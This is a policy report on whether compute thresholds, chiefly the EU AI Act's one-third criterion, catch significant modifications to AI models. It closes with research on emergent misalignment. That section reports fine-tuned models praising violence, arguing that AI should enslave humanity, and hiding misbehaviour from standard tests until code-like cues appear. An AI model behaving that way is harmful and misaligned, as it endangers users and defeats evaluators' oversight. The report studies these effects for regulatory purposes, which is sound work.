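# Detecting significant modifications to AI models that fall below compute thresholds

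## How AI models are changed after training

Companies often modify an AI model that someone else trained before they use it. Suppose two companies start from the same open-weight model, meaning one that its developer has published for anyone to download. The first company trains it a little further on ten thousand example conversations, at trivial cost. The second spends heavily to retrain it on an enormous new collection of text. A regulator who cannot examine every modified model in depth has to decide which of the two needs fresh scrutiny. The second company used far more computing power, but its model may behave much like the original with more recent knowledge. The first company's model may now answer requests that the original refused.

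### Weights, pre-training and FLOP

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a fixed procedure for combining them with an input to produce an output. The weights start more or less random. Pre-training is the first training run and usually by far the largest. The developer feeds the model text split into tokens, each a word or part of a word. The model predicts the next token, and an algorithm adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. Over trillions of tokens, this builds the model's general abilities.

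Engineers measure the work in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic such as one multiplication. FLOP here is a count and not a speed. For the common type of language model, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give this approximation:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

In the formula C ≈ 6PD, C is the training compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The six is the sum of roughly two operations per parameter to process each token and four more to work out how the parameter should change. One of the Commission's examples is a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, which comes to about 7.5 × 10²² FLOP.

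In this example, both companies start from that model. If the first company's ten thousand conversations average 1,000 tokens each, one pass through them requires about 2.3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, or three millionths of the original training compute. If the second company adds 1.5 trillion tokens, it uses about 3.4 × 10²² FLOP, or 45% of the original compute. Because the parameter count doesn't change, it cancels out, and each share is the number of new tokens divided by the number of original training tokens.

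The formula assumes that every weight takes part in processing every token. In models that route each token through only part of the network, only the active weights count. A developer can also estimate compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the fraction of that peak they reached. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele et al., 2025), a study by outside experts for the Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), compared 23 pairs of estimates and found that the two methods differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. An error of that size hardly matters when the two companies' figures differ by five orders of magnitude.

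### Changes that leave the weights alone

A company can change how a model behaves without changing its weights or using any training compute. It can change the prompt by writing standing instructions that precede whatever the user types, adding a few worked examples, or asking the model to reason step by step. It can also alter settings such as temperature, which controls how random the choice of each token is, or generate several answers and keep the best.

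In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software searches a collection of documents and adds the relevant passages to the prompt. This again involves no training and leaves the weights unchanged, but it can have serious consequences in use. Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, give the example of an industrial maintenance assistant that draws on outdated manuals and endangers the workers who rely on it.

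Tools let the model call other software, such as a search engine or a program that runs code. Scaffolding is the program around the model that breaks a task into steps, feeds results back in and may run several copies of the model together. A firm can build both without training the model, although each answer then takes more computation to produce. Training the model to use a particular tool is fine-tuning, and it changes the weights.

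### Changes to the weights

Fine-tuning means further training of an existing model. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer supplies inputs paired with the desired outputs, and the algorithm adjusts some or all of the weights to bring the model's outputs closer to them. For a given model, the compute required depends on the amount of data. Erben and colleagues estimated 3.5 × 10²³ FLOP for Llama 3 405B, a Meta model with 405 billion parameters, or about 1% of its pre-training compute. They assumed 9,000 training steps of 16,000 examples each, with 1,000 tokens per example. The number of examples per step was an educated guess, so the 1% is reliable only as an order of magnitude. A developer can also continue training on plain unlabelled text, as the second company does, and then only the budget and the supply of text limit the compute.

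Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weights and trains small additional matrices alongside them. For example, a weight matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has 16.8 million entries. LoRA can represent the change to it as the product of two thin matrices, say 4,096 by 8 and 8 by 4,096, which together have 65,536 entries, or about 0.4% as many. LoRA reduces compute by much less than this, because every token still passes through the whole network. Erben and colleagues count four operations per token for each frozen weight, compared with six for an ordinary one, so by their count LoRA needs roughly two-thirds of the FLOP of full fine-tuning on the same data. Much of its practical advantage is that it needs less memory. Whether LoRA changes the weights depends partly on how the change is described, because the original numbers stay the same but the additions alter what the network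 computes, and a developer can merge them into the originals afterwards.

Reinforcement learning uses a score instead of desired outputs. The model produces answers, people or another program grade them, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to favour answers that scored well. The amount of compute used varies enormously. The research institute AllenAI trained Tülu 405B with direct preference optimisation, a related method that uses pairs of better and worse answers. Erben and colleagues estimate that this took about 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, roughly 1/80,000 of the original model's training compute. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, is the other extreme among their examples, with about 20% of its compute used for training after pre-training.

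The token formula can also badly understate the compute used in reinforcement learning, because the model must generate its own training data. AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself, needed about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP to generate each move by search and only about 10¹¹ FLOP to train on it.

Distillation trains one model, the student, to reproduce the outputs or internal representations of a more capable teacher. Only the student's weights change. The usual formula gives the compute for training the student, and running the teacher adds about two operations per teacher weight for every token. The European Commission's guidelines, however, do not require counting the compute used to train the teacher. A student can therefore be more capable than the compute counted for it would suggest.

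In unlearning, the developer adjusts the weights so that the model loses particular knowledge, for example about biological weapons. The compute depends on the method and data, as with other fine-tuning, but is probably modest. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), a companion study for the JRC, stresses that adding a skill to a model is much harder than removing one.

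Pruning removes weights that contribute little, sometimes followed by a short round of training to repair the damage, so it uses anywhere from no training compute to as much as a small fine-tuning job. Quantisation stores each weight at lower numerical precision, such as four bits instead of sixteen, so that the model fits on smaller hardware. When done after training, it alters practically every weight but needs no training compute. Pacchiardi and colleagues therefore treat the strength of the quantisation, such as the number of bits, as the only useful measure of its extent. They expect pruning, quantisation and unlearning mostly to degrade performance. The number of weights that change is clearly a poor guide to the compute used, because quantisation after training changes nearly all of them with no training compute, while LoRA leaves the original weights unchanged but uses almost as much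 compute as full fine-tuning.

### Where the model ends and the system begins

Pacchiardi and colleagues distinguish changes to a model from changes to a system, which is the model together with the interface and other components that people use. Under this distinction, fine-tuning, unlearning, pruning and quantisation change the model. Prompting, scaffolding, tool use and sampling methods are system-level techniques, which may improve results on some tasks but do not modify the underlying model. They set aside changes of file format, chips or calculation method that leave the outputs identical.

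The European Law Institute had suggested that a chatbot might count as adaptive if it adjusts its answers during a conversation. Pacchiardi and colleagues reply that such a chatbot, like one that remembers a user's preferences between conversations, only changes the input the model receives, so the system may have adapted but the model has not. They do not list retrieval as an example, but the same reasoning covers it.

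The distinction between fine-tuning and system-level changes is awkward in some cases. In prompt tuning, an algorithm learns a set of numerical values to place in front of the user's input. The study classifies this as fine-tuning even though all the base weights stay fixed, but it classifies an equally effective prompt written by hand as system-level. It also classifies steering, which intervenes in the network's internal activity while it runs, as system-level.

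Hacker and Holweg prefer a single scale of customisation, running from prompts and settings, through retrieval and custom chatbots that combine retrieval with elaborate prompts, to fine-tuning and distillation. They reason that any output is the joint product of the original developer and whoever customised the model, and that inputs and context shape behaviour alongside training. Their example is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot whose behaviour deteriorated rapidly through its exchanges with users. A position on the scale does not determine legal status, though. In their reading of the law, a company that uses a model without fine-tuning or otherwise modifying it normally remains a deployer, roughly a professional user.

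The JRC study's line seems more workable than Hacker and Holweg's scale for deciding whether a new model exists, because it gives the regulator two definite objects to compare. It leaves out gains from better scaffolding, which training compute doesn't measure either. Hacker and Holweg's scale is better suited to tracing a harmful output back to whoever caused it. If a regulator used the scale to define new models, nearly every business customer would be a modifier to some degree.

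### Providers and modifiers under the EU AI Act

The distinction between models and systems matters legally because the EU AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, sets separate duties for each. A general-purpose AI model can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and others can build it into many different systems. Some of these models carry systemic risk, meaning large-scale risk (for example to public health, security or fundamental rights) that is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

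The provider is the person or body that develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name, whether for money or for free. A downstream modifier is anyone who changes the model, other than the original provider or someone acting on its behalf. When a customer fine-tunes a model through the developer's online service, it may be unclear which of them modified it. The Commission regards control over the weights as an important factor in deciding this.

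According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, those who modify a model become providers only in exceptional circumstances, when the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. For the modification alone, these new providers must document their changes for the authorities and for firms that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Open-source models are exempt from some of these requirements. If the original model carried systemic risk, the new provider must also notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and mitigate its risks, report serious incidents and secure it against attack.

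*Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* (Endal, Vcric and colleagues, 2025), a guide by compliance practitioners, puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of global annual revenue. The Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026.

Firms therefore take care over which side of the line they fall on. Endal and colleagues describe an IT company that sells a chatbot platform based on OpenAI's GPT-4, with its own prompts and retrieval, under a new name. The company concluded that it was not a provider of the model but decided to keep technical documentation anyway. Unique AI, a Swiss firm that builds AI agents for banks and insurers, likewise based its classification on leaving the original model unaltered. These are the companies' own classifications, reached with advisers, not rulings by a regulator. Hacker and Holweg, however, argue that a firm that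 puts its own brand on somebody else's general-purpose model should count as its provider even if it changes nothing. On their view, a firm called Prompt Company would take on provider duties if it named the model "PromptCompany-GPT", but not if it named it "UnicornGPT".

Because models can be changed after training, the law cannot leave all the duties with the original developer. If another organisation fine-tunes a systemic-risk model on hate speech, the original developer may never learn of it. Unless that organisation itself becomes a provider, nobody has a duty under the Act's systemic-risk rules to assess the resulting model.

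## Compute thresholds for modified models

Under Recital 97 of the EU AI Act, an explanatory paragraph that precedes the Act's articles, modifying or fine-tuning a general-purpose model can produce a new model, but the Act doesn't specify when. The European Commission set out the conditions in guidelines whose content it approved on 18 July 2025.

### The one-third criterion

Under the overarching test in paragraph 62 of the guidelines, downstream modifiers become providers only when their changes bring about "a significant change in the model's generality, capabilities, or systemic risk". A significant change in any one of the three is enough. Paragraph 63 adds the one-third criterion as an "indicative criterion" for recognising such a change.

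Paragraph 64 covers modifiers who cannot be expected to know the original model's compute, for instance because its provider never disclosed it, and who cannot estimate it either. They instead compare their own compute with a fixed threshold. If the original model carries systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴. Otherwise it is a third of 10²³ FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10²². The Commission normally regards a model as general-purpose if its compute exceeds 10²³ FLOP and it generates language, or images or video from text.

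The compute criterion for modifications is only indicative. On whether a model is general-purpose at all, the Commission explains that there are exceptions on both sides of the 10²³ FLOP threshold, so a model below it can still qualify if it is general enough. It gives no such explanation for modifications. But a modification that used little compute and greatly increased systemic risk would seem to meet the significant-change test in paragraph 62 while falling far short of the compute criterion in paragraph 63. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), a law firm's analysis, also concludes that compute is not the only possible trigger. In its general FAQ, however, the Commission tells companies that they become providers "specifically when" they use more than a third of the original model's training compute. A firm that fine-tunes with little compute would understandably rely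 on that sentence, so paragraph 62 alone may rarely make a firm a provider in practice.

The guidelines don't bind providers, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission has said it will base its enforcement on the guidelines, and it can revise the criterion without amending the Act. As of April 2026, the FAQ on the Commission's AI Act Service Desk repeated the test, the one-third criterion and both fallback values, with a warning that the approach may change. The Commission also summarises there the amendments to the Act that it had proposed. They mostly concern deadlines for high-risk systems, relief for smaller companies and the division of supervision, and none of those it lists would change the rule on modified models. The Commission can also adjust the 10²⁵ threshold through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, which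 would also change the fallback for systemic-risk models.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer trained a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. By the formula C ≈ 6PD, the training took 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is below 10²⁵ FLOP, so the Act doesn't presume that the model carries systemic risk. One third of the original compute is 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Another company fine-tunes the model on 100 million tokens, which is about 100,000 conversations of 1,000 tokens each. The fine-tuning uses 4.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, 50,000 times less than the one-third criterion. To exceed the criterion, the company would have to train on more than 5 trillion tokens.

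| Case | Compute (FLOP) | Tokens, for the 70-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning in the example | 4.2 × 10¹⁹ | 100 million |
| Threshold in the April 2025 draft | 3.3 × 10²¹ | 7.9 billion |
| Fallback, original compute unknown | 3.3 × 10²² | 79 billion |
| One third of the original compute | 2.1 × 10²⁴ | 5 trillion |

If the company doesn't know the original compute and can't estimate it, the bar falls to about 79 billion tokens, roughly 1/63 of what it would otherwise be. The drop varies by model, from almost nothing for one trained with just over 10²³ FLOP to nearly a hundredfold for one just below 10²⁵. For a systemic-risk model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the bar falls fivefold. Not knowing the original compute never raises the bar for a model above the relevant threshold, so modifiers have a reason to find out the true figure.

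Modifiers can usually estimate the original training compute of an open-weight model, because the published files show the parameter count and many developers report the number of training tokens. The fallback is more relevant to closed models whose developers disclose neither number. A customer that fine-tunes such a model through the developer's online service also can't use the formula to calculate the compute of its own modification, because it doesn't know the parameter count. It probably can't estimate that compute from hardware either, because the developer runs the chips.

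The European Commission chose a relative criterion so that modifiers of large and small models would be treated equally. Training on a given amount of text takes more FLOP on a larger model, so modifiers of large models would reach a fixed FLOP threshold after training on less text. Setting the threshold as a fraction of the original compute removes this effect. A model with 7 billion parameters trained on the same 15 trillion tokens has the same threshold of 5 trillion tokens, even though a third of its original compute is only 2.1 × 10²³ FLOP. The fallback threshold of 3.3 × 10²² FLOP reintroduces the inequality, since it corresponds to 79 billion tokens for the larger model and about 790 billion for the smaller one.

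The relative criterion lets a modifier add more data to a model if the developer trained it on more. If the developer had trained the 70-billion-parameter model on 30 trillion tokens, the threshold would be 10 trillion. Doubling the original training data doubles the threshold, although nothing suggests that it halves the effect of a given amount of new data on the model.

### What the Commission changed after the April draft

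The European Commission's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines*, published in April 2025, first proposed much stricter thresholds, both of them fixed. The Commission would have presumed that a modifier was a provider once the modification used more than a third of the general-purpose threshold, then 10²² FLOP. For systemic-risk models, the limit was a third of 10²⁵ FLOP.

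For the 70-billion-parameter model, the final criterion is about 630 times higher than the April one. A factor of 10 comes from the higher threshold for general-purpose models, which the Commission raised after deciding that several of its smaller reference models were unrepresentative. Academic groups and research non-profits had built those models purely for research. The remaining factor of 63 comes from replacing the fixed number with a share of the original compute.

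The April draft also contained a rule on combined compute for modifications of models that did not carry systemic risk. The modifier would become the provider of a systemic-risk model if the compute for the original model and the modification together exceeded 10²⁵ FLOP, and if the modifier knew, or could reasonably be expected to know, how much compute had gone into the original. The Commission reasoned that nobody would have assessed the original for systemic risk, so the original provider's work could not cover the modified version. In the example, the modifier would reach this threshold after about 8.8 trillion additional tokens.

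That rule is missing from the July section on modifiers, in which the European Commission imposes systemic-risk duties only where the original model already carried systemic risk. The omission matters less than it seems, because the Act's own presumption rests on the cumulative compute used to train a model. A modifier who becomes a provider by using more than a third of the original model's training compute would probably still face that presumption if the total exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. If the original used less than 7.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, any modification that brings the total above 10²⁵ must use more than a third of the original's compute.

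The gap affects original models trained with between 7.5 × 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ FLOP. Suppose the original model used 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and the modification used 1.5 × 10²⁴. The total is 1.05 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but the modification used only a sixth as much compute as the original. The April draft would have required the modifier to assess systemic risk for the resulting model, but under the July criterion the modifier would not count as a provider.

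### Notification and the scope of the duties

A modifier that becomes a provider has basic duties only for the modification and the data used for it, though a modifier based outside the EU must normally also appoint a representative there. The duties are much heavier when the original model carries systemic risk, because the Commission then considers the modified model to carry systemic risk too.

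In that case, the modifier must notify the Commission within two weeks after the modification passes the threshold, or after it becomes known that it will. Companies allocate computing power in advance, so a modifier planning a very large run may have to notify the Commission before the run ends. The modifier must give its compute estimate to two significant figures and explain how it reached that estimate, including any approximations. The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, a web page that accompanies the formal text, directs companies to submit notifications through EU SEND, a secure platform. In the July text's passages on notification, the Commission refers to the modification threshold as "paragraph 60", although it is in paragraph 63.

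The modifier can argue in its notification that the model doesn't carry systemic risk, for example because its capabilities fall short of those of the most advanced models. The modifier bears the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. The Commission won't accept safety measures as a reason for exemption, since in its view the model still poses systemic risk even when those measures mitigate it.

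In April the European Commission stated that a modifier's systemic-risk duties would extend beyond the modification, and that the modifier would have to assess the modified model anew. The July text lacks that sentence. But the Commission applies the limit "to that modification" only to documentation, copyright and training data, so the modifier presumably still has to assess the whole model. Assessing only the change would make little sense anyway, because the danger often comes from combining a small change with abilities the model already had.

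### Repeated modifications and those below the threshold

The July text doesn't settle whether compute from successive modifications counts cumulatively. If a company trains the 70-billion-parameter model on another 1.2 trillion tokens every few months, each round uses 8% of the original compute. Each round alone is well below the one-third threshold, but the cumulative total passes it in the fifth round, at 40%.

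Orrick advises companies to keep a running total of the compute used across modifications, citing the European Commission's emphasis on responsibility over a model's whole life cycle and recital 111 of the Act, which refers to cumulative compute. This seems a sensible precaution, and counting each modification separately would make the criterion very easy to avoid. The Commission's Service Desk FAQ does not address the question.

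The problem is harder when several companies modify a model in turn. If three companies each add 3 trillion tokens to a model trained on 15 trillion, they together use 60% of the original compute, although each uses 20%. Perhaps the third company should count the first two companies' training, but it may have no way of knowing how much they did. It is also unclear which model is the "original" for the third company. If it is the version that the company received, the baseline is 21 trillion tokens instead of 15 trillion, and the threshold rises from 5 trillion to 7 trillion. These questions do not arise for the original provider, because the Commission treats that provider's later training as part of the same model.

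When a modification falls below the threshold, someone is still responsible for what the modified model does. Orrick notes that neither the Act nor the guidelines state who, and infers that it is the original provider, unless the modifier markets the model under its own name. However, the Act doesn't require modifiers to tell the original provider anything, so on this reading the provider could be responsible for changes it never hears about.

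Orrick proposes writing the missing duties into contracts. The original provider could require the customer to report modifications promptly, allow audits, supply documentation and cover any fines that the customer's changes cause. It could also restrict the kinds of fine-tuning allowed. This works for a commercial model with identifiable customers but is difficult for an open-weight one. If the licence restricts modification, the provider can lose the Act's open-source exemptions, which depend on users being free to change and redistribute the model. The Commission accepts proportionate, safety-oriented limits on use in dangerous applications, but Orrick notes that it hasn't defined which terms qualify. For open-weight models, contracts therefore seem unlikely to reveal most of the modifications that the compute criterion misses.

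### How American laws count later training

American legislators have treated later training differently. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, covers "frontier" models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting both the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer applies to an earlier model. But the statute defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, that much compute themselves, so a company that uses little compute to fine-tune someone else's frontier model appears to fall outside it.

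SB 53 also requires a frontier developer to publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one, regardless of how much compute the modification used. The report covers, among other things, the model's intended uses and restrictions, and developers with annual revenue above $500 million must add summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk. The law doesn't define "substantially modified", but these large developers must explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide when a modification is substantial enough. A small amount of fine-tuning could therefore require a new report, but the developer sets the standard for its own models.

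Under SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed in September 2024, anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, at a cost above $10 million, would have created a new covered model. Less extensive fine-tuning would have produced a "derivative", for which the original developer kept important responsibilities. The compute threshold for fine-tuning was fixed at about a third of the general threshold of 10²⁶ operations, which makes it closer to the Commission's April draft than to its final rule.

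The version of New York's RAISE Act that the state legislature passed in June 2025 also covered models distilled from a frontier model at a compute cost of more than $5 million. Whether a student model was covered therefore depended partly on its teacher's compute, whereas the Commission does not count the compute used to train the teacher. Lawmakers later amended the Act to bring it closer to SB 53.

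### The case for a bright line, and its loopholes

The best argument for a compute threshold is that a company can check it before modifying a model, using the planned parameter count and number of tokens. With a threshold based on test results, the company would have to build the modified model, run hundreds of tests and then argue about whether the results differ significantly. In its April draft, the European Commission called benchmarks, the standard sets of test questions for models, too immature to classify models reliably. It wanted a criterion that small companies could easily apply, and it considered compute an imperfect proxy but the best available for legal certainty.

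The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reports that a Commission spokesperson called the 10²³ criterion fairly straightforward for companies to assess. It is less straightforward for outsiders. The article cites a count by Epoch AI, a research organisation, which identified at least 201 models trained with that much compute and another 126 that might have been. A regulator without access to a company's records may find it hard to verify whether a model meets the threshold.

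The high threshold also limits the number of companies with new duties. The European Commission wants the vast majority of developers to be able to build on existing models without much paperwork, and requiring it for every hobbyist's fine-tuned model would probably make the few cases that deserve attention harder to find. Enforcement may be fairly gentle even for models above the threshold. The AI Office, the Commission department that supervises these models, has relied mainly on technical discussions with companies and expects to use formal powers when those are insufficient, according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*.

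These are good reasons for having a simple rule but not for setting the threshold at a third. The European Commission bases the figure on its expectation that a modification of that size will change the model significantly, involve a lot of new data and alter systemic risk in ways the original provider could not reasonably foresee. It calls the criterion "primarily forward-looking" because few modifications currently reach it. That justifies the threshold only if the modifications below it are mostly harmless. In April the Commission assumed that no existing downstream modification significantly changed systemic risk, but experiments with small amounts of fine-tuning cast doubt on that assumption.

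*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) describes four ways to preserve or improve capabilities while using less training compute. Developers can fine-tune an existing model, use one model to help train another, enlarge a trained model instead of training a new one from scratch, or use more compute when the model answers. The paper mainly concerns thresholds for whole models, such as the Act's 10²⁵, but the same techniques weaken a threshold for modifications. Fine-tuning is the clearest case, because it builds on all the compute the original developer used. Using more compute for each answer adds nothing to the training count.

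The European Commission's counting rules can also undercount the compute used for models trained on synthetic data, meaning training examples that an algorithm or another model has generated. In its Service Desk FAQ, the Commission requires developers to count the compute used to generate such data only if the data are not publicly accessible. If two companies fine-tune the same model on identical synthetic examples, but one generates them privately and the other downloads them from a public collection, the second company reports less compute for the same resulting model.

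## Whether compute tracks changes in behaviour and risk

A regulator who relies on compute alone to decide which modified models need scrutiny assumes that modifications using more compute change a model's behaviour more, and that risk rises with the size of the change. If both assumptions hold, a modification that uses little compute adds little risk, and the regulator can safely ignore it.

There is solid evidence that the performance of models trained from scratch improves fairly predictably as developers add compute, data and parameters. Pistillo and Villalobos describe these patterns, called scaling laws, as the foundation of compute thresholds. But scaling laws compare whole models. They help developers predict how much better a model would be if it were trained with ten times the compute, not how a finished model would change if it were trained further with a millionth of its original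 compute.

### The emergent misalignment experiment

The best-known counterexample came about by accident, according to *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026). Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on programming requests paired with code that contained security flaws. The users in these examples hadn't asked for insecure code, and the assistant didn't warn them about it. The fine-tuned model then gave harmful or hostile answers on subjects unrelated to programming. For example, it suggested violence as a way to make money quickly and argued that AI should enslave humanity. The researchers first reported this effect, which they named emergent misalignment, in 2025, and *Nature* published their paper in January 2026.

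The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time and gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time on eight selected, unrelated questions, compared with 0% for the original GPT-4o. Nature Asia's *人工知能:整合性のとれていない大規模言語モデルはタスク間で悪影響を広げる可能性がある* (2026), a Japanese-language summary from the journal's publisher, reports these figures and says the effect also occurred in other models, including Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. The 20% is probably too high as a general estimate. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that Betley's group picked the eight questions afterwards because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6%.

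Betley and colleagues also trained two kinds of control model, one on secure code and the other on insecure code that users had requested for educational purposes. Neither showed broad misalignment on the original tests, so training on code did not seem enough to cause it, even when the code was insecure.

The secure-code control matters most for compute thresholds because it uses about as much compute as the insecure version. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (Costa and Vicente, 2026) repeated the comparison on four models, using the same training recipe for both kinds of code. Each model was asked the eight questions 30 times, and GPT-4o graded the answers from 0 to 100, with higher scores for better-aligned answers.

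| Model | Before fine-tuning | After secure code | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.3 | 93.6 | 41.9 |
| GPT-4o | 93.2 | 95.7 | 67.7 |
| Qwen3 | 93.1 | 82.1 | 61.0 |
| Qwen3.5 | 88.8 | 83.5 | 53.5 |

The two Qwen models also lost some alignment after training on secure code, so even harmless fine-tuning can reduce alignment. But the versions trained on insecure code scored between 21 and 52 points lower than those trained on secure code. No measure of compute could have predicted that difference. A test of general knowledge would not have revealed it either, since Costa and Vicente found no statistically detectable loss on MMLU, a standard exam covering 57 subjects.

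The experiment takes very little compute. Schreiber and Goldstein repeated it with 5,400 code examples, training each model on them once in 43 steps. They found the largest effect in DeepSeek-V3.1, an open-weight model. If the examples average 1,000 tokens, the fine-tuning used 5.4 million tokens. DeepSeek trained the underlying V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the fine-tuning used at most about 0.00004% as many. The one-third criterion is roughly 900,000 times higher.

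### How reliably the effect appears

Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o but found it much less reliable in open-weight models. They trained one version of each of 12 open-weight models on secure code and another on insecure code, and ran each experiment twice with different random seeds. Each model then completed 240 neutral sentence openings three times. Given the opening "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would", the version of DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on secure code wrote about ending the friendship, while the version trained on insecure code wrote about going after the person with a gun.

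Only two of the 12 models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, became significantly more misaligned than their secure counterparts with both seeds. Another three did so with one seed. DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B both have more than 200 billion parameters, and across 13 models, including GPT-4o, larger models tended to show larger effects (r = 0.67).

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, found no clear relationship between a model's size and how much fine-tuning increased its misbehaviour. They fine-tuned eight open-weight models on 13 datasets with the same settings and tested for eight kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception and discrimination. Their score is the increase in misbehaviour as a fraction of the largest possible increase, so a model that misbehaved 20% of the time before fine-tuning and 60% afterwards would score 0.5. On average, Ministral-3-14B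 scored 0.565, Llama-3.3-70B 0.306 and Qwen3.8-27B 0.001.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because Schreiber and Goldstein's correlation depends on models above 200 billion parameters, and Domingues and colleagues tested none that large. The extreme scores Domingues and colleagues report also need some caution. Ministral lost almost seven percentage points on tests of ability, so part of its score may reflect a less competent model. The fine-tuning method was applied to only some of the components of Qwen3.8-27B, and each combination was trained only once. Still, the same data and settings altered some models severely and others hardly at all, which is a problem for any rule based only on the size of the training run.

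The content of the training data made at least as much difference as the choice of model. When Schreiber and Goldstein trained models on reckless medical advice instead of insecure code, all 12 models became more misaligned, compared with 28% of the runs on code. The gap is partly because their test questions about safety and harm are closer to medicine than to programming. For 12 of their 13 datasets, Domingues and colleagues also trained control models on the same prompts with good answers, and these models showed almost no increase in misbehaviour.

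Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, doubt that the phenomenon is as robust as earlier work claimed. They trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct alternately on risky and safe financial advice. At first, as few as 40 safe examples seemed to cure the misalignment, and more risky advice didn't bring it back. They then noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they matched the lengths, they could misalign the model again, and most of the apparent quick cure disappeared. This weakens claims about how models recover from misalignment, but it doesn't support using compute as a measure, because nobody could have inferred the effect of answer length from the number of operations.

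Within a single training run, more training makes emergent misalignment more likely. Schreiber and Goldstein tested their models at intervals and found that most of them learned the task before they became misaligned. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the task by step 8 without significant misalignment, which appeared as training continued to step 40. In five of the seven affected runs, stopping early would have avoided misalignment while preserving at least 90% of the task performance. They conclude that emergent misalignment is an avoidable result of overtraining.

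That conclusion seems too optimistic in general, because with the medical data no stopping point both avoided misalignment and kept 90% of the task performance. Even where early stopping works, the difference in compute between 8 steps and 40 is far too small to detect with a compute threshold. The researchers also prevented much of the damage without changing the amount of compute. They retrained GPT-4o with the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment to the weights, at 3% of its default. This removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance.

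Additional training can also hide misalignment. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Even when insecure code made up 90% of the mixture, the model gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4% of the time. The rate rose to 25% when the model was told to format its answers as Python code, which resembled the training data. With only 20% insecure code, the rate with the same instruction was 22.3%.

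In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained models on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 helpful conversations. The models could then pass the standard tests but still misbehaved when the prompt contained cues related to code. The extra training increased total compute and made the change harder to find. They also re-examined the educational control and found significant misalignment in GPT-4.1 when the questions resembled the training prompts. Some models that later studies classed as unaffected may therefore have changed in ways that the test questions didn't reveal.

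### Cheap gains in capability

Emergent misalignment concerns what a model tends to do, but very little compute can also improve what a model is able to do. In 2023, Tom Davidson and colleagues reviewed techniques for improving finished models, including better prompts, tools, scaffolding and fine-tuning. They measured each improvement as a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a developer would have to increase the original training compute to get the same result. Most of the techniques produced a gain of more than 5x, and some more than 20x, although only on particular tasks. Fine-tuning typically used less than 1% of the original training compute.

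Since then, developers have learned to train models to reason at length before they answer. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues showed how little fine-tuning this can take in their 2025 study s1. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an Alibaba model, on 1,000 questions with worked reasoning that a Google model had produced. Training took 26 minutes on 16 Nvidia H100 chips. The share of the original compute follows in three steps:

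- The chips can each perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second, so in 1,560 seconds they could do at most 16 × 1,560 × 10¹⁵ ≈ 2.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.
- Alibaba trained the original model, with about 32.5 billion parameters, on up to 18 trillion tokens. By the formula C ≈ 6PD, this took about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP.
- The share is therefore at most 2.5 × 10¹⁹ / 3.5 × 10²⁴, or about 0.0007%.

On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition with 30 problems, the model's score rose from 27% to 50%. It reached 57%, with no further training, when the researchers made the model keep reasoning past the point where it would have stopped. The test is small, and the 0.0007% figure excludes the compute Google used for the model that wrote the worked reasoning. But someone who already had the 1,000 examples could have produced the improved model for very little money.

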